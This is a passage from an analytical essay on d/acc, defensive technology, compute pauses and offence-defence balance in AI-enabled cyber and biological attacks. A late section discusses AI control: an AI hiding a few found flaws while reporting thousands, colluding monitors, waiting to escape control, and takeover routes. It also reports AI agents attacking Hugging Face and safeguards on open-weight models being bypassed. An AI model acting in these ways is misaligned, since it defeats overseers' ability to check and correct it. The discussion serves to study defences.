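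Delaying the dangerous technologies is harder, because it takes coordination that governments may not manage. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying AI might still be worthwhile even if nobody could delay other threats such as synthetic biology, because AI probably carries the largest transition risk. But that doesn't justify waiting for centuries, because each further year of AI safety research would probably achieve less than the last, and somebody might build another dangerous technology in the meantime.

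### Buterin's case for defence and decentralisation

Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He thinks people are freer where defence is easy. He believes Switzerland could survive as a country that devolves power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum partly because its mountains are hard to invade. Similar terrain helped the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, stay out of reach of states. He sees the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy.

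These cases are hand-picked, and Afghanistan is a mountainous counterexample. Buterin himself credits Swiss political skill as well as terrain. His more convincing argument is that good defences leave governments with fewer reasons to coerce people. If computers are secure, police have less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. Fast vaccine development likewise reduces the pressure to punish people who spread a disease.

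Buterin came across a related problem while advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds projects in the Ethereum community according to how many people donate to them. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other donors considered harmful. At his suggestion, the next round let people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated it. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to respond to harms than to reward benefits, so even democratic organisations often leave responding to harms to a small board. If a technology prevents the harm, the group doesn't have to decide how to respond.

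He divides protective technology into four fields. In physical defence, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supplies stop. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, not from the blasts and initial radiation. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite network that helped keep Ukraine online during its war with Russia.

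The biological field is mostly about airborne disease and includes air filters, far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in occupied rooms, and sewage monitoring. Buterin also wants local laboratories to be able to make vaccines from published instructions, and people everywhere to have a vaccine or other protection within a month of an outbreak.

In *d/acc* (2025), his follow-up essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus, and stay at home if infected. The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose each case would otherwise infect five people, and the cautious 60% neither catch nor spread the virus. Each case then infects two others, so the outbreak still grows. If filtered air prevents more than half of those remaining infections, the outbreak dies out.

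Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Web browsers already provide some of this defence by running programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that stops them from opening arbitrary files. Buterin also promotes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing others. Someone could use a digital passport to prove their citizenship without revealing who they are, which would let websites keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

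Information defence addresses cases where people disagree about who is misleading whom. For example, Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), favours notes with approval from users across the political spectrum over notes that are merely popular.

Buterin matches three of these fields to ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, making a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Defences against these would also work against a terrorist or an army, so nobody needs to know in advance who will attack.

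Protective technologies would do little to stop people from handing control to AI without being forced to. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay giving an employee's personal views, describes companies whose AI can do almost everything better than people can. Owners who insist on human managers fall behind, so they have a strong incentive to hand over control. Buterin raised a similar worry in 2023. He would build AI as tools that respond continually to a person, and later link people to it more closely through brain-computer interfaces. But the human brain might still be slower than the AI, and he expects competition to favour civilisations where people play a lesser role.

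He insists on decentralisation because he believes central authorities are often a source of danger. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He also rejects decentralised acceleration that doesn't favour defence, because where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently.

### Whether anyone can sort the technologies

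This approach depends on distinguishing protective technologies from dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate them for long. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, he wrote that technologies are so intertwined that suppressing the bad ones would mean ending all technological progress. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science worked for perhaps five years.

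Delaying a dangerous technology by five years might be enough for differential development, which only requires a delay until the defence is ready, though it would not satisfy anyone who hopes to suppress the technology permanently.

Buterin admits that the categories are imperfect. He thinks nuclear weapons favour attack and nuclear power favours neither side, and he expects some technologies to change roles over time. He replies that people also disagree about which policies increase freedom, yet they don't give up on freedom as a principle. This is a fair answer for an air filter, but it is less helpful for an AI that finds flaws in software, because the same list of flaws can help maintainers repair the software and help attackers exploit it.

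In the autumn of 2026 this became an urgent practical problem. *The Silent Consensus* describes a series of disclosures, which some called "Black October", that frontier AI systems had found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. The disclosures were part of a rush to repair software before malicious actors used the same ability. Because the protective technology was also the dangerous one, nobody could speed up one and delay the other, and defenders could only try to use it first.

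Buterin would rather limit what a model can do than who can use it. He praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving high-level offensive hacking out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, an Argentine news report from October 2026. He fears a society in which people's credentials and nationality decide which models they can use.

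Giving defenders early access to a flaw-finding model means limiting who can use it. Removing the model's ability to find flaws treats everyone equally but probably leaves defenders with a weaker tool. British and American government evaluators scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. A programmer looking for flaws would presumably find fewer with K3 than with those models.

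In the longer run, Buterin expects software to favour the defender. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports his argument from September 2026 that an AI capable of proving difficult theorems can also prove that a program is secure. This method, called formal verification, still requires programmers to define "secure", and Buterin concedes that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and miss something important. He keeps almost 90% of his wealth in cryptocurrency, which suggests that he believes his argument but also gives him a reason to want it to be true.

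### Liability and a "soft pause"

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, speeding up the good technologies is not enough, and governments also have to slow the bad ones. Buterin acknowledged in 2025 that his first essay had no specific plan for slowing them, and he proposed two measures.

Buterin prefers legal liability, under which victims can sue those who caused the harm. He thinks rules written for today's technology go out of date too quickly. California's proposed SB-1047, for example, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek then trained its v3 model, which Buterin considered state of the art, for $6 million.

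Buterin would put liability first on users, because they decide what an AI does. Developers would then have a reason to build systems that follow their users' intentions closely, since customers would want protection from lawsuits. Some users are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to developers and to the deployers who offer an AI as a service.

He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment on the way to causing a catastrophe. If OpenAI's models had gone on from Hugging Face's computers to cause mass deaths, Hugging Face might have had to pay too. That seems unfair to a company that is itself a victim, but it would give every bank and laboratory a strong reason to secure its machines.

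The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. iProUP puts Moonshot's value at $30 billion. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, damages for 3,000 deaths would take all of it, so the risk of a million more deaths would give the company no further financial reason to be careful. After an extinction, there would be nobody to sue. Liability also doesn't apply to armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

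In January 2025, the news site Bitcoinist quoted him as saying that he would want a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware if he became convinced that the world needed something stronger. The button could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

Manufacturers would build a secure chip into new industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would issue digital signatures, and the hardware would stop unless it received all three. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the three bodies could not keep a favoured company's or army's hardware running without keeping everyone else's running too. Inspectors could check at random that the hardware complied.

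Buterin argues that the button would do developers little harm until someone used it. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency, though he gives no evidence for that figure. As in Gan's model, the pause would help only if people used the time well.

The scheme makes it hard to exempt armies, but equally hard to exempt a hospital that relies on the same kind of hardware, so the signatories might hesitate to stop anything. Hardware sold before the scheme began would lack the chip, and a state with its own factories could secretly make more hardware without it.

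The pause's effect would also fade. If better methods doubled each processor's capability every year, they would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in a little over three years and a 99% cut in under seven. Buterin guesses that a laptop can do what a supercomputer did about five years earlier. He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, meant to allow time for better defences.

### How much central control this concedes

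Buterin concedes a lot here for someone who distrusts central authority. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI. A government that captured or threatened one of them would gain the same power. Requiring only two signatures would make a wrongful shutdown harder, but would also let two bodies overrule a justified alarm from the third.

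This power is still narrow, since the signatories could use the button to stop everyone but not to favour an ally. Buterin contrasts this with a proposal from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the United States race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its hardware. Buterin thinks this would combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. He would rather negotiate equal limits for everyone, which would require rival states to agree.

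By November 2026 Buterin was ready to support a slowdown without waiting for an emergency. Voters in ten American states had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed limits on building them. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin responded that slower growth in compute "seems quite net good". Because algorithms keep improving, he expects today's data centres to do in four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. The delay would therefore be short, and it would give defenders time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also expects a one-year delay in AI to set science back by much less than a year, because other things also limit research.

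This is a change from 2023, when slowing even one sector made him uneasy. His argument about algorithms also implies that the faster algorithms improve, the less time a slowdown gives defenders.

In late November, Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, discussed the idea that the most careful companies should race ahead of the others. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" and asks employees who think their AI company is reckless to resign and explain their concerns publicly. Scott Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open an option he calls "plan C", in which companies that take safety seriously build as large a lead as they can and pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They then concentrate on making one AI safe and release it just before their less careful rivals catch up.

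Buterin objects with Alexander's own distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Logical debate is asymmetric because it favours whoever is right, whereas violence works equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks racing for a lead is closer to violence, since any company that believes it is the responsible one can justify it. In a passage summarised in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that if several companies tried plan C, each might see the others as a threat and speed up.

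Buterin's alternative combines publicly available models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. An earlier report, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), also mentions splitting up a model's weights, which could prevent any one holder from running it alone. Buterin claims only medium confidence in these proposals. If governments never agree on oversight, a careful company could still follow Alexander's plan, but Buterin's would depend much more on defences, and attackers could download the same public models as the defenders.

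### Who pays for protection

*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) observes that Buterin, in *My techno-optimism*, combines aims that people often think conflict, including profit and safety. These conflict most when protection benefits people who don't pay for it. A company can sell a lock to a householder, but a system that detects epidemics early also protects everyone who refused to contribute. Buterin admits that his preference for decentralisation makes the problem worse, because a company that gives up central control of its product often loses its usual way of making money.

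Donors have paid for some of this work. In 2021, a windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu funded two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid emergency and then supported medical research in India. Balvi funds vaccines, air-quality monitoring and research on far-ultraviolet light, and requires every project to be open source. iProUP reports that Buterin more recently committed $40 million to secure hardware, biological defence and cybersecurity.

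Private investors can help develop protective technology when someone will buy it. The startup investor Entrepreneur First started a programme called def/acc for founders working on defensive technology. In its introduction to an interview with Buterin, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said that founders receive living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First gets an option to invest $250,000, and it then spends another 12 weeks helping them prepare to raise more money.

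Buterin's $40 million would cover 160 investments of that size. But Moonshot is worth 750 times as much as his commitment, so donations and small investments are unlikely to be enough for protective technology to keep pace with AI.

Some protective technologies can pay for themselves because people also want them in ordinary times. Solar panels and batteries provide clean power every day and keep a building running when the grid fails. Liability would bring in more private money, since owners who could be sued over hijacked machines would have a reason to pay for security.

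Governments often pay for protection that nobody can sell, but Buterin worries that central planners will abuse their power or spend too much on present problems. He has instead promoted quadratic funding, in which a sponsor provides a pool of money and small donors decide how to divide it. A project's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. This formula rewards broad support: a hundred people who give $1 each produce a score of 10,000, while one person who gives $100 produces 100. Buterin reports that in practice quadratic funding often became a popularity contest, and that projects people depend on without noticing received nothing.

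His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. He thinks people are bad at judging a project's total value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons jurors have no time to make, and the models that best match the jurors' answers count most towards the result.

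Deep funding should suit open-source software, where programmers can trace which programs depend on which. It would be harder to use for air filters or vaccine stockpiles. And these methods only divide up money that a donor or government has already provided.

### Defectors and fatal mistakes

Buterin hopes to change what developers want to build. He thinks asking them to be more selective will appeal to them more than asking them to stop, and he expects a general slowdown to favor whoever cheats on it most successfully. Developers who disagree with him, however, can carry on as before.

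He therefore wants defences that work no matter who is in charge. An air filter protects people whether or not the maker of a pathogen promised restraint. This gives defence an advantage over a voluntary pause, which one determined laboratory can defeat. But the defences must be ready before the dangerous technology arrives, and the defectors decide when that happens.

Developing protective technology too late matters most when the first failure would leave nobody alive to repair the damage with the next version of the technology. Differential development tries to have the fix ready before the failure. This seems feasible for pandemics, because cleaner air and faster vaccine production should help against many pathogens that do not exist yet.

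Superintelligent AI is harder to defend against because defenders can prepare only for attacks they can imagine, and such a system might find others. Buterin believes that once AIs are more powerful than people, nothing could restore the balance. If he is right, a pause would have to come before that point, and the secure chips would already have to be in most of the world's industrial AI hardware.

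## Whether defences can keep up with AI-enabled attack

Developing protection first helps only if the protection is in place when attackers get the means to attack. This was tested for software in 2026, when AI models became able to find serious flaws in widely used programs and turn them into attacks. The models' developers gave selected defenders a head start, and within months open-weight models began to catch up. There is less evidence on biological attack, and hardly any on defending against an AI that pursues its own goals.

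### How investment shifts the balance

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

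To break into a program, an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not found and repaired. According to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, better tools for finding flaws at first mostly help attackers find what the defender missed, but eventually the defender finds every flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. On average, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws.

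| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Flaws that only the attacker finds | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

*An invented program with 100 flaws, which the two sides search independently.*

Better tools make this defender worse off until p reaches 50%. Even at 99%, the attacker will probably find a way in.

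The defender does much better by getting the tools first. If its chance of finding a flaw rises to 90% while the attacker's stays at 10%, only one usable flaw remains on average instead of nine. Once the attacker also reaches 90%, the number returns to nine, provided the two sides' tools find different flaws. If the attacker's AI finds only what the defender's AI has already found, nothing is left to exploit. So the lasting value of a head start depends on how much the two searches overlap and how quickly programmers add new flaws.

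Spending more on defence can also bring diminishing returns. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), offensive AI both strengthens attacks and makes the other side's defensive AI less effective. For example, attackers can learn to fool a program that monitors a company's network. This loss of effectiveness grows as the defender invests more, because there is more defensive AI to undermine. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose some of it by investing more.

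Small changes in the relative speed of attack and detection can matter more than either side's total spending. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get past several defences without being detected. Suppose there are ten, and at each one the attacker is as likely to get through as to set off an alarm. The chance of passing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If AI makes attackers twice as fast while detection stays the same, the chance of getting past each defence rises to about two in three, and the chance of passing all ten to 1 in 58. The defender would need 17 defences to restore the original odds.

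It is hard to predict whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. But defenders, unlike attackers, can slow things down. For example, a bank can require a person to approve large transfers, and a company can lock an account after suspicious activity.

History doesn't settle the matter either. One argument for optimism is that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that this rate does not measure the balance between attack and defence. Nuclear weapons, for instance, make attack enormously destructive, but governments have mostly avoided using them.

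### Technologies without an adequate defence

For some technologies, more investment may never favour the defender. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

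In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably solve global problems together or stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will want to cause destruction. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, 8,000 people would. No city could defend itself against them, and delaying the discovery by ten years would only postpone the disaster unless somebody used the time to change those conditions.

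Bostrom's remedy is much more preventive policing and global governance, the sort of central power that Buterin wants good defences to make unnecessary. But if there is a black ball, none of the protective technologies on d/acc's list would defend against it. Nobody knows whether one exists. Humanity has survived every invention so far, but this is weak evidence against a black ball, because people could only observe a history in which they had survived.

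### How long the head start lasts

A few companies usually develop a new AI capability first, at great expense, and others reproduce it later at much lower cost. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner does not think governments can keep a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, restricted for long. She compares the attempt to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where each advance lets people build a bomb with less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil to extract it from. She would prefer governments to modestly lengthen the buffer before such capabilities spread, by delaying open release and forecasting dangerous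 capabilities earlier, and to use the time to build defences.

The buffer is long enough only if it exceeds the time defenders need:

spare time = attackers' lag − (time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to deploy the fixes)

Researchers usually measure the lag using open-weight models, because the makers of these models cannot monitor who uses them. The research group Epoch AI calculates that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. In October 2025, it estimated the lag at about three months.

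In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of closed models. On 70 short tasks, some requiring more than ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

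AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as of October 2026. These figures show no clear trend. They could also be too low, since *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that applied to Epoch's general estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight.

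When the best closed models improve suddenly, open-weight models only a few months behind can still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its figure for the lag does not predict when open-weight models will match the leap that two closed models made in April 2026.

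### What defenders did with it

Those two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Two companies reached this level in the same month, so no single developer could have held the capability back. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

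Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview before any general release, an approach known as staged access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers, states that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding flaws is the first of the three steps, so this count is a much weaker guide to how many of them users are now safe from.

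Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the fullest account of the later steps. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One bug was 20 years old. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports. An organisation without skilled engineers would probably get less out of the same model.

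Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Mozilla writes that the industry had previously considered it unrealistic to eliminate attacks using these flaws, and had tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

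*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. A published fix gives an attacker clues about the flaw it repairs. The model used these clues to build working attacks against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours and every successful one finished within 48, while Firefox delivers updates weekly.

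| Case | Attackers' lag | Defenders' time | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, shortest lag | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Firefox, longest lag | 7 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| A slow organisation, shortest lag | 4 months | 6 months | −2 months |
| A slow organisation, longest lag | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| A published Firefox fix, fastest attack | 12 hours | up to 7 days | as low as −6.5 days |
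| A published Firefox fix, slowest attack | 48 hours | up to 7 days | as low as −5 days |

*The month for Firefox is its burst of repairs in April 2026, which did not remove every flaw. The slow organisation's six months are an invented example.*

Mozilla could use Mythos Preview months before open-weight models could do similar work. But each repair gave attackers clues, which started a second, much shorter race that Mozilla could lose. The head start therefore created some of the exposure, because it led to more repairs.

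The experiment also showed that defenders had not found all of Firefox's serious flaws after six months of work with some of the best AI available. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that was previously unknown to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October.

Still, the test favoured the attacker in some respects. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation, before they could repeat the attack for $1,000. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome and never broke in, though they caution that a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded.

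Faster delivery and more careful publication would narrow the gap. Mozilla announced on 29 October that it would stagger the release of certain fixes (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). An attacker usually has to break through two layers of Firefox's protection, so Mozilla will try not to reveal clues about both at once. It already keeps some of the tests that accompany fixes private until users have the update.

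Even then, an update protects only those who install it. One reader who commented on Schneier's (2026) post about the Firefox repairs, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, realised that he had neglected to update his phone's browser for two weeks. Browsers can update themselves, but hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that they can't stop and restart whenever a fix appears.

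*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions whether Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable result applies to everyone, because the result assumes that defenders invest in their defences. Leading technology companies do, but many other organisations may not. If attackers improve and a hospital does not, the hospital never reaches the stage where more investment favours it.

Cheap open-weight models make these neglected targets more attractive. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. At such prices, an attacker can try thousands of small organisations that were previously not worth the effort. The open-weight models' safeguards offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64%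 and 100% of the time. That result comes from Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals.

The same models are available to defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, because open-weight models seem to give more help to organisations that are better able to use them, which leaves the weakest defenders further behind.

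### Biology

Software defenders have an unusual advantage because one repair can reach 200 million Firefox users in days, whereas the human immune system can't be updated that way. Having better AI than the attacker may not help much against biological threats. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

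It is less clear how much AI helps a would-be attacker, because answering questions is different from doing the work by hand. By December 2025, the best models outperformed people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at solving laboratory problems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks represented the main steps of producing a virus. Among the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

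This trial is the best direct evidence available, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into capable virologists. It doesn't show that the models gave no help, because only about nine people completed the core sequence, too few to detect even a doubling of the success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps people with training, or the effect of the far stronger models of 2026.

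If an attack did happen, defenders would have to respond while infections grew exponentially. For example, authorities might detect an outbreak at 100 infections, with the number doubling every five days.

| Protection arrives after | Total growth | Infections by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.6 times | about 260 |
| 1 month | 64 times | 6,400 |
| 100 days | about 1 million times | about 105 million |

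*An invented outbreak in which people do not change their behaviour and nobody becomes immune.*

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020. Volunteers received the first doses of a trial vaccine about two months later, but no Western country authorised a fully tested vaccine until that December. Designing the vaccine took only days, so even if AI made design instantaneous, it would save very little time unless it also shortened testing and manufacturing. The G7 countries later backed a target of 100 days, which would be a great improvement but still too slow for the outbreak in the table. Buterin's goal of protection within a month would be fast enough to help.

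Cleaner indoor air slows an outbreak from the first day, which leaves more time to prepare a vaccine. If filters and ultraviolet lamps slowed the outbreak to one doubling every ten days, there would be about 100,000 infections after 100 days instead of 105 million. But refitting buildings takes years, so the work has to happen before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. Stockpiled masks cost less, and governments can hand them out in days.

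Screening DNA orders could stop some attacks before they start. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones, which takes far less time than making and delivering the DNA. Screening protects everyone only if nearly every supplier does it, because an attacker can look for one that does not. Toner lists screening as one way to use the buffer, along with vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. She thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun by 2025.

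### When the attacker is the AI itself

In all these cases, people carry out the attacks and AI is their tool, so defenders can use the best AI against them. If a frontier model itself becomes the attacker, the defenders' most capable tool may be another copy of the same model.

Defenders can check an AI's work instead of trusting it, which works well against mistakes and false reports but poorly against deliberate omissions. Mozilla's engineers could confirm that a reported flaw was real by reproducing it, but they had no comparable way to confirm that the model had reported every flaw it found. An AI trying to keep a way into the world's computers could report thousands of genuine flaws and leave out a few.

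A weaker model, which people have more reason to trust, could also watch the stronger one. This is part of a wider approach that researchers call AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if its goals turn out to be bad. Hugging Face did a crude version of this when it used GLM-5.2, an older model from a different developer, to help defend against OpenAI's agents. Monitoring becomes less effective as the gap in ability grows, because the weaker model may not understand what it sees. Using several monitors adds little if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, or if they cooperate with the model they are watching.

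Some protections don't depend on trusting any AI. Human approvals, limits on data transfers and account lock-outs slow down an AI just as they slow down a criminal. They also slow down useful work, which gives companies a reason to remove them.

How well a monitor protects against an AI depends partly on whether people let the AI try again after it is caught. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of an AI's attempts to escape control. If the developer shuts the system down for good the first time it catches one, the AI can succeed only on its first attempt, and its chance of doing so is 1%. If the developer instead fixes the immediate problem each time and keeps the system running, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

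Even the 1% is probably too optimistic for a very capable system, because it could wait until it expected to succeed. A monitor's record against clumsy attempts would then be weak evidence of how it would perform against that one. Defenders in ordinary security learn from breaches and repair the damage, but nobody could do so past the point of no return that Scott Alexander describes. Toner says explicitly that her argument for adaptation does not cover this danger. She writes that people have long experience with new technologies that give bad actors more power, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

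### What resilience can still achieve

The resilience view of Narayanan and Kapoor is still reasonable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of spread of an AI capability. It recommends adaptation alongside controls on AI, because those controls become less feasible as more developers reach the frontier and also block beneficial uses. A society can adapt by making a harmful use less likely, by defending against it, or by limiting the damage afterwards. For an attack on the power grid, that could mean prosecuting hackers, separating the grid's controls from the internet, and giving hospitals backup generators.

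Backup generators would help in a blackout even if an AI that nobody controlled had caused it. An AI that had to disable thousands of independent systems to disempower people would also run more risk of discovery than one that had to disable only a few. Resilience might therefore make a takeover by a superintelligent system less likely, even if it could not save anyone after the takeover had succeeded.

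The alternative to strengthening defences is to limit the spread of AI capabilities, which is also difficult. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. By contrast, a town can improve its water company's security without any foreign government's agreement.

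However, technology alone may not deliver the safety its supporters expect. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance (pt 1)* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence, and that the outcome depends largely on strategy and politics. Missile defences, for example, can be destabilising, because a country that fears losing its ability to retaliate may build more missiles or strike early. The essay makes a partial exception for biology, where some defences seem very promising and a defence such as an air filter does not threaten anyone's ability to retaliate.

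Building resilience also takes time. Toner is pessimistic about humanity's chances if AI advances so quickly that several new kinds of attack, economic disruption, international turmoil and possible loss of control all arrive within a few years. The buffer could be too short even for a single threat, for example if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Refitting buildings and replacing hospital equipment would take years, but the measured lag in cyber capabilities is at most seven months. An extra year before the next jump in capability would greatly help the slowest defenders.

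## How competition between developers wears restraint away

A company that delayed its next model to give defenders more time might fall behind a rival that did not. It can therefore want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down itself. How strongly competition pushes companies this way depends on how close the race is, how much they would gain by winning, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

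### A race in which safety costs speed

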